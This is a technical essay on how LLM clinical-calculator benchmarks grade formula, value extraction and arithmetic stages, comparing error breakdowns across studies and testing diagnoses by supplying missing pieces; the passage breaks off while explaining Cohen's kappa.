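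It is unclear how often errors cancel in clinical calculations, but studies in other fields show that right answers with faulty working are fairly common. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of 154 correct physics answers, or 16%. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found faulty working in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 on a set of mathematics questions. They chose questions on which a smaller model's correct answers all had faulty working, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

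Cancellation explains only some of these cases. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws in the smaller model's correct answers and attributed 22 to numerical coincidence, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another 15 were errors that couldn't affect the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value.

### Fewer cases at each later stage

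Each failure removes a case from the conditional rates of all later stages, so those rates become less certain. With n cases left, the standard error of a conditional rate CC is roughly √(CC × (1 − CC) ÷ n), so having a quarter as many cases doubles the standard error.

In Wang and colleagues' version without formula lookup, only 437 of 940 cases passed the formula stage. That is enough for an overall estimate, but it averages about nine cases for each of the 51 remaining calculators. If the model extracted the values correctly in eight of nine cases for one calculator, its conditional correctness would be 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 98%.

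When most answers fail at an early stage, little evidence remains about arithmetic. In *Newman Error Analysis*, Ellerton and Clements (1996) asked pupils in Malaysia and Australia how many boys were in a room of 20 children if there were four more girls than boys. Of the 145 Malaysian pupils, 90% got it wrong, nearly all at comprehension or transformation. None of the errors fell under process skills, but this is weak evidence of good arithmetic because only about 15 pupils answered correctly.

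The cases that reach the arithmetic stage may also have easier arithmetic than the rest, because a model is more likely to know the formula for a common, simple calculator. In Khandekar and colleagues' study, GPT-4 made fewer formula errors after it was given a solved example, but its arithmetic failure rate among cases that reached that stage rose from about 17% to 24%. The newly included cases may have been harder, although the example could also have changed how the model worked.

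Conditional rates are risky for comparing models. If one model selects the right formula for 90% of questions and another for 50%, their arithmetic rates cover different sets of questions. A fairer comparison uses only the cases where both models got every earlier stage right, or gives both models the same formula and values. Evaluators should also report the number of cases beside every conditional rate, so readers can distinguish 90% of ten cases from 90% of a thousand.

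## The errors that stage grades tell apart

A failed stage shows roughly where a calculation went wrong, but a model can fail the same stage in several ways. Wang and colleagues divide the errors into eight types. The last column of the table shows which grade an answer with each type of error would usually fail under their judge prompts.

| Error type | Example | Grade that fails |
|---|---|---|
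| Wrong or invented formula | Adds a point to the Wells score for leg clots because no other diagnosis is likelier; the real rule only subtracts two points when one is at least as likely | Formula |
| Wrong value | Reads a heart rate of 76 as 176 | Values |
| Clinical misreading | Takes "abdomen was diffusely distended" to mean no fluid, where the reference counts mild fluid | Values |
| Missing value | Leaves a past stroke out of a bleeding-risk score and gets 2 instead of 3 | Values |
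| Missed demographic adjustment | Omits the factor of 0.742 for women in the MDRD kidney equation, so the result is 35% too high | Final answer |
| Unit error | Records a weight of 150 lb correctly, then uses 150 in an equation that needs kilograms | Final answer |
| Arithmetic error | Adds 1 + 2 + 1 and gets 5 | Arithmetic |
| Rounding error | Rounds the time between heartbeats from 0.789 to 0.8 seconds, which changes a corrected QT interval from 450 to 447 ms | Final answer |

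The Wells and stroke examples are real responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which Khandekar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues printed.

Three of the eight error types cause a failing grade on values, and three others usually cause one only on the final answer, so the four grades separate the errors into only four groups. A separate conversion stage would identify the unit errors, and a patient-specific equation would identify the missed adjustments. Wang and colleagues need their second set of judge prompts to distinguish a misread number from a misinterpreted finding.

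The judge found 2,460 errors in Llama 3.1 8B's responses: 757 formula errors, 426 arithmetic errors, 308 missing values, 305 clinical misreadings, 301 wrong values, 204 unit errors, 148 missed adjustments and 11 rounding errors. Formula errors were the most common single type, but the three types that fail the values grade (missing values, clinical misreadings and wrong values) total 914.

Some of these labels are more useful than others. Wang and colleagues define clinical misreading only for point scores, and Llama failed 316 of the 339 point-score cases in their cleaned set. If the judge kept to the definition, it applied the label to 97% of those failures, which does little to help a developer decide which ones to fix first. The unit label is more selective. It applies only to equations, and the judge used it for 204 of 551 failures (37%).

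### GPT-4's errors in 2024

GPT-4 labelled the earliest error in each wrong answer. Khandekar and colleagues checked 200 of these labels and found that 89% were right. The table gives the results for GPT-4's own answers, with and without a solved example in the prompt. "Knowledge" means knowledge of the formula or rule.

| | Knowledge | Extraction | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no example | 57% | 30% | 13% |
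| Share of errors, with example | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Share of all cases, no example | 35% | 19% | 8% |
| Share of all cases, with example | 20% | 13% | 16% |

With the example, extraction errors fell by about a third as a share of all cases but barely changed as a share of all errors. Computation errors doubled, partly because more responses reached the arithmetic without an earlier mistake.

Without an example, knowledge errors made up at least half of the errors for all eight models in the study. The share was highest for the two models trained specially on medical text, PMC-LLaMA (96%) and MediTron (97%). The knowledge category comes first, so it can include responses that never get started on the problem, and the high shares probably don't mean that these two models knew the least medicine. MediTron answered only 0.4% of the questions correctly without an example but 26% with one, and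 Khandekar and colleagues attribute its poor results to its lack of training in following instructions.

### Cumulative scores in CMedCalc-Bench

Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-32B scores 55.6% on knowledge, 54.2% on extraction, 53.9% on unit conversion and 42.2% on calculation for equation-based calculators. They conclude that calculation is the bottleneck because the score falls most at that stage.

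But these scores are cumulative, since a case that fails one stage fails all the later ones. Consistent with this, no model's score rises from one stage to the next for any type of calculator.

Dividing each stage's score by the previous stage's score gives the share of answers that were correct at that stage among those correct up to that point. For Qwen, the extraction rate is 54.2 ÷ 55.6, or about 97.5%. The next table lists these rates for all five models on equation-based calculators, first without a solved example and then with one.

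| Model | Knowledge | Extraction | Unit conversion | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 56% / 62% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 100% | 78% / 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% / 72% | 97% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 89% / 94% |
| GPT-4o | 60% / 69% | 97% / 99% | 98% / 100% | 87% / 87% |
| o1 | 68% / 75% | 96% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 75% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% / 74% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 86% / 89% |

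Knowledge is the weakest stage for every model here. Zhang and colleagues miss this because they start their comparison at the first score and ignore the drop from 100% to it. Qwen lost 44 points on knowledge and 12 on calculation.

The same conversion gives these rates for the other two kinds of calculator. Descriptive calculators turn a description into a grade.

| Model | Rule-based: knowledge | Rule-based: extraction | Rule-based: last stage | Descriptive: knowledge | Descriptive: last stage |
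|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 32% / 42% | 92% / 98% | 56% / 76% | 56% / 77% | 67% / 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% / 47% | 96% / 96% | 58% / 88% | 67% / 75% | 77% / 87% |
| GPT-4o | 47% / 47% | 96% / 98% | 57% / 89% | 71% / 76% | 74% / 90% |
| o1 | 53% / 54% | 94% / 98% | 72% / 88% | 75% / 85% | 75% / 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% / 53% | 98% / 98% | 66% / 89% | 76% / 84% | 85% / 88% |

Across all 30 combinations of model, prompt and calculator type, knowledge was the first error in 53% to 90% of the failures.

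The rates for the last stage may be somewhat too high, because its scores may include correct answers from calculations that failed an earlier stage. A low rate can also be misleading. Without an example in the prompt, o1 had the lowest calculation rate on equations, but it was more accurate when it gave only an answer (52.3%) than when the prompt asked for step-by-step working (48.6%). Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain this, and the form or rounding of its answers may have mattered more.

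The near-perfect rates for unit conversion may also overstate how well models convert units, because many questions require no conversion and presumably pass automatically. A model could therefore fail often on the few that do need one. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which includes a test with 709 calculation tasks, lists unit conversion among the problems that remain after training. But it counts unit errors under "other", together with bad formatting, and gives no figures, so readers can't tell how common they were.

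### Equations and point scores

GPT-4 did worse on point scores than on equations. Based on the category results that Khandekar and colleagues report, it answered 45% of equation questions and 25% of point-score questions correctly without an example. With an example, it answered 60% and 36% correctly. The gap between individual categories was wider, with GPT-4 scoring 78% on physical measurements and 28% on severity scores when given an example.

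One reason is that point scores need more inputs than equations, an average of 9.8 compared with 2.8 in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. A model that got each input right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of them right in about 92% of equation cases but only 74% of point-score cases.

Point scores also require more judgement. Their arithmetic is mostly adding small whole numbers, yet without an example, between 28% and 44% of the responses that reached the last stage failed there. Most of those failures probably came from turning findings into points, as when GPT-4o gave no point for well-controlled hypertension. A solved example, which shows how to do this, raised every model's last-stage success rate, by up to 31 percentage points. It would be less likely to improve a model's addition that much.

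Wang and colleagues would count many of these errors under values, while Zhang and colleagues count them in the last stage. Extraction therefore looks nearly solved in Zhang's study but remains a major source of error in Wang's.

The example improved the models' knowledge of the scoring rules much less. Of the five models, only Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 improved by more than a point, probably because a solved example explains only part of a score. In the HAS-BLED case that Zhang and colleagues print, the explanation spells out the criteria the patient meets but lists the rest only as "no risks", so a model can't learn from it what counts as an unstable clotting test.

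Descriptive calculators involve almost no arithmetic, so they show errors of judgement more clearly. In one case, GPT-4o identified a gallop rhythm (an extra heart sound) and wrote that it suggested heart failure. It then put the patient in Killip class I, which is for patients with no signs of heart failure. The reference answer was class II. The model found and interpreted the sign correctly but didn't apply it to the scale.

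### Missing and contradictory data

Zhang and colleagues' 400 uncomputable cases consist of 200 for equations and 100 for each of the other two types. The table shows the share of these cases that each model correctly declined to calculate.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 46% | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 66% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 53% | 48% |
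| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 28% | 54% | 21% |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 6% | 59% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 55% | 51% |
| o1 | 32% | 40% | 44% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped every model except DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because listing the inputs makes it easier to notice that one is missing. Adding a solved example then made every model except o1 more likely to produce a number instead of declining. The same kind of example had improved accuracy on answerable questions, so a developer who chose a prompt by accuracy alone could make a model less likely to decline when it should.

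An unanswerable example made the models decline more often, with the largest increase in HuatuoGPT-o1, from 30% of the cases to 87%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the baselines differ. With an ordinary example, DeepSeek-V3 declined 55% of the cases in the main results and 64% in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison only on uncomputable cases, so it doesn't show how many answerable questions the models would have declined.

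A decision is sometimes possible even when data is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish these cases from those where missing data prevents a decision. It used 16 scores that add up points and compare the total with a threshold. One is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. The threshold for high risk is two points.

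A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk even if the note leaves out everything else. But if a patient has hypertension, the note doesn't mention diabetes and it rules out the other criteria, the total could be 1 or 2, so the risk is undetermined. In general, if S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow and T is the threshold:

- The patient meets the threshold if S_min ≥ T.
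- The patient doesn't meet it if S_max < T.
- The answer is undetermined if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scores that it had explained correctly, so that its mistakes couldn't be due to not knowing the rules. These are the results for four of the eight models. The first three columns of figures come from a step-by-step prompt, and the last from one that also told the model to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

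| Model | Complete data | Missing data, can decide | Missing data, can't decide | Can't decide, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 81% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 96% | 36% | 43% |

The models were nearly perfect with complete data but often gave a firm answer when there wasn't enough information. When GPT-5.2 had to answer without reasoning, it recognised only 11% of the undetermined cases. Of the 125 errors that all eight models made with the step-by-step prompt, 102 came from replacing missing information with a plausible value. Another 18 came from treating any gap as a reason to decline or to assume the worst.

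Across models and prompts, accuracy on undetermined cases and accuracy on decidable cases tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.45. Watanabe and colleagues argue that reducing premature answers inevitably leads to more unnecessary refusals, but Gemini 3 Pro is a counterexample. The cautious prompt raised its score on undetermined cases from 50% to 67%, and it still got every decidable case right. Llama 4 Maverick fits the claim better, since its score on decidable cases fell from 81% to 62%. Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 30 cases, so small differences mean little.

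Whether filling in a value is an error also depends on the convention for missing information. A model that recorded every unmentioned criterion as "false", in line with Zhong and colleagues' prompt, would fail many of the undetermined cases. An evaluator should therefore state in the prompt whether an unmentioned criterion means "no" or "unknown".

When a point score has missing items, the reference answer can include the lowest and highest possible totals as well as the label "cannot be computed". A grader can then accept a refusal to give the exact score but still expect an answer about the patient's risk when the known facts are enough to determine it.

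### Errors in 2026 systems

For the strongest systems, not knowing the formula is no longer the main problem with common calculators, and arithmetic errors have largely disappeared where code does the calculation. These systems still make extraction errors and answer prematurely.

Some of the evidence on knowledge comes from Watanabe and colleagues. Before their main test, a physician checked whether each model could explain the 16 scores. GPT-5.2 explained 14 correctly, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each explained 15, and o3-pro explained all 16.

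GPT-4o also explained 15 of the 16, although it had passed the knowledge stage in only 47% of Zhang and colleagues' rule-based cases. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different scores and Zhang and colleagues' notes were in Chinese. Their knowledge stage may also count failures that have little to do with knowledge. In one case they list as a knowledge error, the model replied only that it couldn't accurately calculate a pneumonia severity score. Asking a model to explain the rule separately, as Watanabe and colleagues did, would help to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to apply it.

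When the prompt didn't include the formula, the GLM models that Krohn-Grimberghe tested failed mainly because they calculated powers and logarithms inexactly, used values from the wrong date or used an unexpected version of the formula. When the prompt included the formula, most of the remaining errors were in extraction and arithmetic. GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools, then solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had still got wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 29 of the 58 remaining failures to GPT-5.2 itself. Those 29 are 2.6% of the full test set, but GPT-5.2 never attempted the cases that GLM had solved, so its true error rate could be higher.

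Zhong and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown of the errors in their system, in which GPT-5.5 writes a program for each calculator and the much smaller Qwen3-8B extracts the values. The system got 146 of 1,100 cases wrong. At least one value was wrong in 80 of them, and every value matched the reference in the other 66. Errors on the Wells score for lung clots, FeverPAIN, the Charlson index and the HEART score came mainly from extraction. Errors on gestational age came mainly from date handling and the form of the answer, and those on steroid conversion came mainly from mistakes in the program.

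Many of these failures can occur despite a high extraction score. The test involves about 6,560 values, so the system's 97.47% match rate means roughly 166 are wrong. Only 80 of the wrong answers involve a wrong value, so some of these errors must occur in the same cases or leave the answer unchanged.

Some of the 66 cases with matching values are also not faults in the programs. When Zhong and colleagues gave the programs the reference values, only 56 cases failed, so in at least ten of the 66 the program would have given the right answer from those values. The extracted values in these cases probably differed from the reference values in a way that the matching ignored, such as the format of a date or a unit.

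Smaller models still make the older kinds of error. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained models such as LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B to write a short script for each calculation. After training, LLaMA3-8B reached 54% on MedCalc-Bench, but the models' scripts still contained wrong coefficients and unit conversions. Both models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

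One of the sample scripts that Ming and colleagues print contains a different kind of error. The patient is a 73-year-old white man with mild kidney disease. The script has the correct MDRD equation, but it uses an age of 49, the coefficient for Black patients and a creatinine of 10.6. The printed result is 49.677, but running the script as printed would give about 6.3. The table may mistakenly combine details from several patients. Checking only the formula would miss these errors, but comparing the values with the note would catch the wrong age and race, and running the script would expose the wrong result.

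## Testing a diagnosis by supplying the missing piece

A failing grade on one stage suggests why an answer is wrong but doesn't prove it. The error may not affect the result, or a second error may make the answer wrong anyway. An evaluator can test the diagnosis by giving the model the correct input for the failed stage and running the case again. If the answer is then correct, the missing input was probably the cause.

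The evaluator can supply the formula, the values or a program that does the arithmetic, separately or in combination. Take the invented model that got 50 of 100 cases fully right. If each piece repaired its own stage and changed nothing else, the results would be:

| Supplied | Cases right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | – |
| Formula | 64 | 14 |
| Values | 58 | 8 |
| Calculator | 56 | 6 |
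| Formula and values | 82 | 32 |
| Formula and calculator | 82 | 32 |
| Values and calculator | 64 | 14 |
| All three | 100 | 50 |

Supplying each piece separately gains a total of 28 points, but supplying all three together gains 50, because 22 cases contain two errors each. An evaluator who tried only single fixes might wrongly blame those 22 failures on something else, such as bad reference answers.

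Two fixes that each work alone can also produce a wrong answer when combined. One of the models that calculated the 55-year-old man's creatinine clearance put 417 µmol/L into an equation that needs mg/dL. Supplying either the converted value, 4.72 mg/dL, or the version of the equation for µmol/L would correct the answer. If the evaluator supplied both and the model again failed to convert, it would put 4.72 into the µmol/L equation and get about 2,126 mL/min instead of 24.

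### Designing the test

The easiest substitution is to recalculate the answer from different combinations of formula and values, as in the follow-through checks. This needs no new response from the model, but it can't show how the model's response would have changed. For example, a model given the right equation may also extract different values from the note.

Researchers who debug AI agents restart the run after a change. In *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of systems that search for evidence in several steps, the system resumes from the next step after each replacement. Editing the record of the old run couldn't show whether the system would have recovered from the fault. *DoVer* (2025) describes a similar procedure for teams of agents, in which a diagnosis remains a hypothesis until editing the blamed step changes the outcome.

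As a control, the evaluator should also rerun the cases with nothing supplied, because some failures will disappear on a second attempt without any help. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B five times on the same 1,100 cases, with settings that make it choose the most likely next word every time. Even so, only 90.5% of cases got the same grade in all five runs when the prompt supplied the formula and the values.

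The test should include cases that were right the first time, because a fix can break them. With the repair method in *DAAF* (2026), agents recovered 62.65% of failed telecom tasks but failed 3.23% of those that had worked. In a clinical calculation, supplying the correct formula can make a right answer wrong if the errors from the wrong formula and a misread value had cancelled out.

### Supplying the formula

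Krohn-Grimberghe tested open-book prompting by adding the benchmark's specification of each calculator to the prompt, including the formula or scoring table, the inputs and their units. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% for GLM-4.6V on 1,100 cases, and from 36.0% to 85.5% for GLM-4.7 on a sample of 275.

Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that remembering formulas accounts for about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty. The gains are large enough to show that many failures came from a missing formula, but the 30-point estimate is unreliable. Both models had access to Python in the baseline runs, through different software, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used Python without being asked. That would explain why GLM-4.6V beat its successor by 16 points.

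Besides supplying the formula, the open-book prompt listed the inputs to extract and replaced the field for free reasoning with fields for values and notes. A cleaner test would use the same output format and access to Python in both conditions.

With added instructions on which hospital visit to use, GLM-4.6V solved 902 of 1,100 cases, and GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of the remaining 198, giving a ceiling estimate of 94.7% combined accuracy. Counting the 19 cases with faulty references or grading and the ten ambiguous ones as correct raises the estimate to 97.4%.

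These figures assume that GPT-5.2 would also solve the 902 cases it never attempted. If it failed 5% of them, the lower estimate would fall to about 90.6%. Running it on a random sample of 100 would be a quick check. If it solved all 100, its failure rate on the rest would probably be below 3%.

The estimate is also closer to a prediction of GPT-5.2's score than to a true ceiling, since a better model could solve some of the 29 cases that Krohn-Grimberghe attributes to GPT-5.2's own errors.

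Krohn-Grimberghe also attributes 5 to 13 points of the difficulty to arithmetic, based on the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 may also read notes better, so changing the model doesn't isolate arithmetic. Giving GLM-4.6V a calculator and nothing else would have been a better test.

### Supplying the formula and a calculator

MedRaC, a pipeline that Wang and colleagues built, supplies the formula and the arithmetic without extra training. It retrieves the formula and adds it to the prompt. The model then extracts the values and writes Python code, which a program runs.

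They also ran versions with only one of the two parts. An LLM judge labelled the errors in Llama 3.1 8B's responses:

| Error type | Neither | Retrieval only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Missing value | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Clinical misreading | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |
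| Unit | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Missed adjustment | 148 | 44 | 93 | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 35 | 17 | 22 |

Each part mainly reduced the errors it was meant to fix. Retrieval alone cut formula errors by 72%, and code alone cut arithmetic errors by 79%. This is good evidence that the judge's labels for these two error types correspond to real causes.

The three types of extraction error fell much less, from 914 in total to 593 with retrieval and 591 with both parts. About half of the drop was in missing-value errors, probably because a retrieved formula also shows the model which inputs to look for.

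With code alone, extraction errors rose to 1,164. A higher failure rate can't explain the increase, because Llama had already failed about 867 of the 940 cases. Failures could have risen by at most 8%, while missing values rose by 40%.

This may be because a model that writes code around a wrong formula looks only for the inputs that formula needs. Writing code may also leave a small model with less room to reason about the note, or make missing inputs easier for the judge to notice. The first explanation fits the table best. Once the model had the right formula, adding code barely changed the number of extraction errors (593 without code and 591 with it). If code itself caused the problem, the number should have risen there too.

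Rounding errors increased in every version. Wang and colleagues suggest that their strict tolerance is responsible, but it presumably applied to all four versions. A likelier reason is that their judge prompt restricts the rounding-error label to responses with the right formula and arithmetic, so fixing those stages makes more responses eligible for the label.

**Accuracy with each part.** Wang and colleagues give accuracy for MedRaC and for the versions without retrieval or without code, but they don't name the model. Zhong and colleagues list the 64.68% for the full pipeline as Llama 3.1 8B's score. That is probably a mistake, because Llama's results for equations and point scores combine to 56.2%. Only GPT-4o-mini's results combine to 64.68%. Its score with ordinary step-by-step prompting fills in the fourth combination:

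| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 30.7% | 25.6% |
| With retrieval | 53.1% | 64.7% |

Code lowered accuracy by 5 points when the model had to remember the formula but raised it by 12 points when the formula was supplied. Exact arithmetic is of little use if the equation is wrong. Adding the separate effects of code and the formula would predict 48% accuracy for the full pipeline, well below the actual result. The comparison is rough because the 5-point drop comes from a different prompt, but the interaction is too large to ignore.

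Ming and colleagues provide further evidence that code helps once a model knows the formula. They trained two copies of LLaMA3-8B on the same calculators. The copy trained to answer directly scored 33.4%, and the copy trained to write code scored 54.4%. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 37.3% and 57.9%. Some of these gains may come from better knowledge of the formulas, because the training scripts included the formulas in comments.

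MedRaC also helped much more with equations than with point scores. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 8% to 70% on equations, but only from 7% to 31% on point scores. For GPT-4o, a solved example worked better than MedRaC on point scores (62% against 51%) and worse on equations (54% against 64%). Wang and colleagues suggest that an example shows how to turn findings into points, which a scoring rule alone does not.

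### Supplying the values

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues came closest to testing all three pieces. They ran the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the corrected MedCalc-Bench test set. The table shows the main combinations.

| Formula | Values | Arithmetic | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | From the note's first 250 words | Model | 25.5% | 40.8% |
| From memory | Supplied | Model | 30.0% | 48.7% |
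| Supplied | Supplied | Model | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Supplied | Supplied | Python | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| From memory | From the whole note | Python | 28.0% | 44.7% |

Supplying the values alone raised accuracy by only 4 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one. Even these gains may overstate the models' difficulty with extraction, because the 250-word limit can cut off values that the model would otherwise have found. Adding the formula then raised accuracy by another 42 and 35 points, respectively.

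Extraction may still matter a good deal, because a model that doesn't know the formula will usually fail even with perfect values. To measure the effect of extraction, the evaluator has to supply the formula and then compare the results from extracted values with the results from correct ones. None of the combinations in the table does this.

Python made less difference than the formula. It added 3.3 points for the smaller model (95% confidence interval −3.5 to 10.4) and 7.1 points for the larger one (0.5 to 14.6). More than half of the larger model's gain came from four calculators, on which its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 90.0%. Three of the four use logarithms or fractional powers, which are hard to work out by hand. On the other 51 calculators, the larger model gained 3.4 points, and the interval included zero.

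Using Python lowered the accuracy of another small model, Mistral-7B, by 7.6 points. The model failed to produce a valid answer in 32% of its attempts. An interpreter does the arithmetic but requires the model to write code, so a model that codes poorly may do better without one.

### Supplying a ready-made calculator

A ready-made calculator already contains the formula and needs only the values, so the model doesn't have to write the program. Goodell and colleagues tested this approach in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, calculator tools cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT. The tools worked better than either retrieving information or running code alone.

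This is strong evidence that the tools work, but weaker evidence about what the models lacked. A calculator tool supplies both the formula and the arithmetic, so its total effect doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison with retrieval and code is more informative, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that retrieval and code work much better together.

When a program does the calculation, the remaining errors are a better measure of extraction. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues wrote programs for 22 of the 55 calculators and had the models supply the values. Both models got about 97% of these cases right, compared with 100% when the programs received the correct values. Extraction errors therefore lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but none of the 22 calculators was a point score.

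Correct values had a larger effect across all 55 calculators, including point scores. They cut the failures of Zhong and colleagues' system from 146 to 56 of the 1,100 cases, a gain of 8.2 points. The same change added only 1.2 points with a weaker set of programs, which GPT-5.5 wrote without looking up the rules or correcting its code after tests. Given correct values, the weaker programs succeeded on 74% of cases, so the gain should have been about 6 points if extraction errors were spread evenly. The extractor may have done poorly on the same calculators as the programs, or the programs may have mishandled the format of the reference values.

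### Faulty pieces and ignored pieces

Substitution works only if the supplied piece is correct. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that 28 of their 55 formula texts were wrong or incomplete, and ten could not reproduce the benchmark's answer. Their text for the sodium correction used 0.016 instead of 0.024, the same wrong coefficient the model used in the case of the 57-year-old man with diabetes. Supplying that text would have repeated part of the error the test was meant to correct. The researchers corrected the texts and reran the affected tests.

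Ready-made tools need the same checks. *AgentMD* describes a system that automatically built more than 2,000 calculators from medical papers. In a manual review of 100 of these calculators, they passed 91.6% of the unit tests, which compare a program's output with a known answer.

A model may still misuse the information it is given. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues examined 60 wrong answers from the larger Qwen model, which had been given the formula, the values and Python. In about half of them, the program used the wrong variables or units even though the correct values were in the prompt. Some programs converted values that were already in the right unit. An evaluator who looked only at the final answers might conclude that extraction had not been the problem, even though the model had not used the supplied values correctly. The stage grades for the new run can reveal this misuse.

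### Comparing substitution with stage grades

An evaluator can also use the stage grades to predict how much a substitution should help, then compare the prediction with the result. If supplying a piece fixes only its own stage, it repairs the cases in which no other stage failed. The number of cases whose first error is in the formula is therefore only an upper limit on how many the correct formula would repair, because later stages may also have failed. Arithmetic is the last stage before the answer, so supplying the correct arithmetic should repair nearly every case whose first error is there.

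The formula grades in Wang and colleagues' study pass this test fairly well. With code but no retrieval, the judge marked the formula wrong in 53.5% of cases. Adding retrieval reduced this to 7.3%, a drop of 46 points, and accuracy rose by 39 points, so roughly 85% of the repaired formulas led to a correct answer. Retrieval may also have improved extraction, but most of the failures that the judge attributed to the formula seem to have been caused by it.

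The evidence on arithmetic is less clear because the judges' results differed. In the version with retrieval but no code, arithmetic was the first error in 32% of failures according to DeepSeek-R1, 17% according to GPT-4o-mini and 7% according to GPT-4.1. This version failed 46.9% of cases, so a working calculator should have raised accuracy by about 15, 8 or 3 points, depending on the judge. Adding code actually raised it by 11.6 points. GPT-4.1 therefore probably missed many arithmetic errors, but the result doesn't show which of the other two judges was more accurate. The comparison is approximate because the accuracy figures may come from a different judge.

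The grades and the substitution test are most likely to agree when a response has only one error and the substitution changes only that stage. If supplying a formula helps much less than the grades predict, the evaluator should first check that the formula is correct and that the model used it, then supply the values and a calculator as well. If accuracy rises sharply, the formula grade may have been right, but other errors may have hidden the benefit of supplying the formula. If accuracy stays low even when the model uses all three, the problem is more likely to be in the reference answers or the final-answer grader.

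## How far the stage grades can be trusted

A stage grade can mislead if the judge grades the step wrongly, or if the step had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

### How well the judge matched human graders

Wang and colleagues compared their judge with two medically trained experts and two students from related fields. All four graded the same 46 responses, which covered five calculators. The table shows how often each pairing agreed, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

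| Stage | Judge and expert | Two experts | Student and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 90% (78–96) | 85% (72–92) | 72% |
| Values | 78% (64–88) | 85% (72–92) | 78% |
| Arithmetic | 88% (76–95) | 89% (77–95) | 67% |
| Final answer | 98% (89–100) | 96% (85–99) | 91% |

The judge looks about as good as an expert, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The largest gap between the first two columns is three cases, on values. The real uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals indicate, because the cases come from only five calculators and a judge that gets one formula wrong will misgrade several cases.

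Graders can also agree and still be wrong. The average that Wang and colleagues give for all pairs of human graders implies that the two students agreed on about 99% of arithmetic grades. But they matched the experts on only 67%, so they probably made the same mistake or both read the instructions differently from the experts.

The design may have inflated the judge's results too. Graders were instructed to review the judge's verdicts as well as the responses, so they may not have graded independently. They were also told that the final answer had already been checked, which makes the 98% weak evidence. GPT-4o's headline score of 43.6% comes from written working, but 35 of the 50 responses first drawn for the study used code, so only about 15 of the graded responses used written working.

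The judge was less reliable at naming the type of error. It agreed with the experts less often than the students did on all six types that Wang and colleagues compared. Agreement was 74% for the judge and 96% for the students on arithmetic errors, 73% and 89% on formula errors, and 75% and 76% on wrong values. The counts of Llama 3.1 8B's errors are rough because they are based on labels like these. The substitution tests give better support for the formula and arithmetic labels.

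The 89% accuracy that Khandekar and colleagues found for GPT-4's error labels has a 95% interval of 84% to 93%. The labels are accurate enough to identify a dominant type of error but not to rank types with similar rates, such as GPT-4's own knowledge errors (40%) and computation errors (33%) when the prompt included a solved example. The classifier saw only wrong answers, so the 89% doesn't measure whether it can detect a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

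### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

If 90% of formulas are right, a judge that passes every formula will agree with a perfect grader 90% of the time without checking anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

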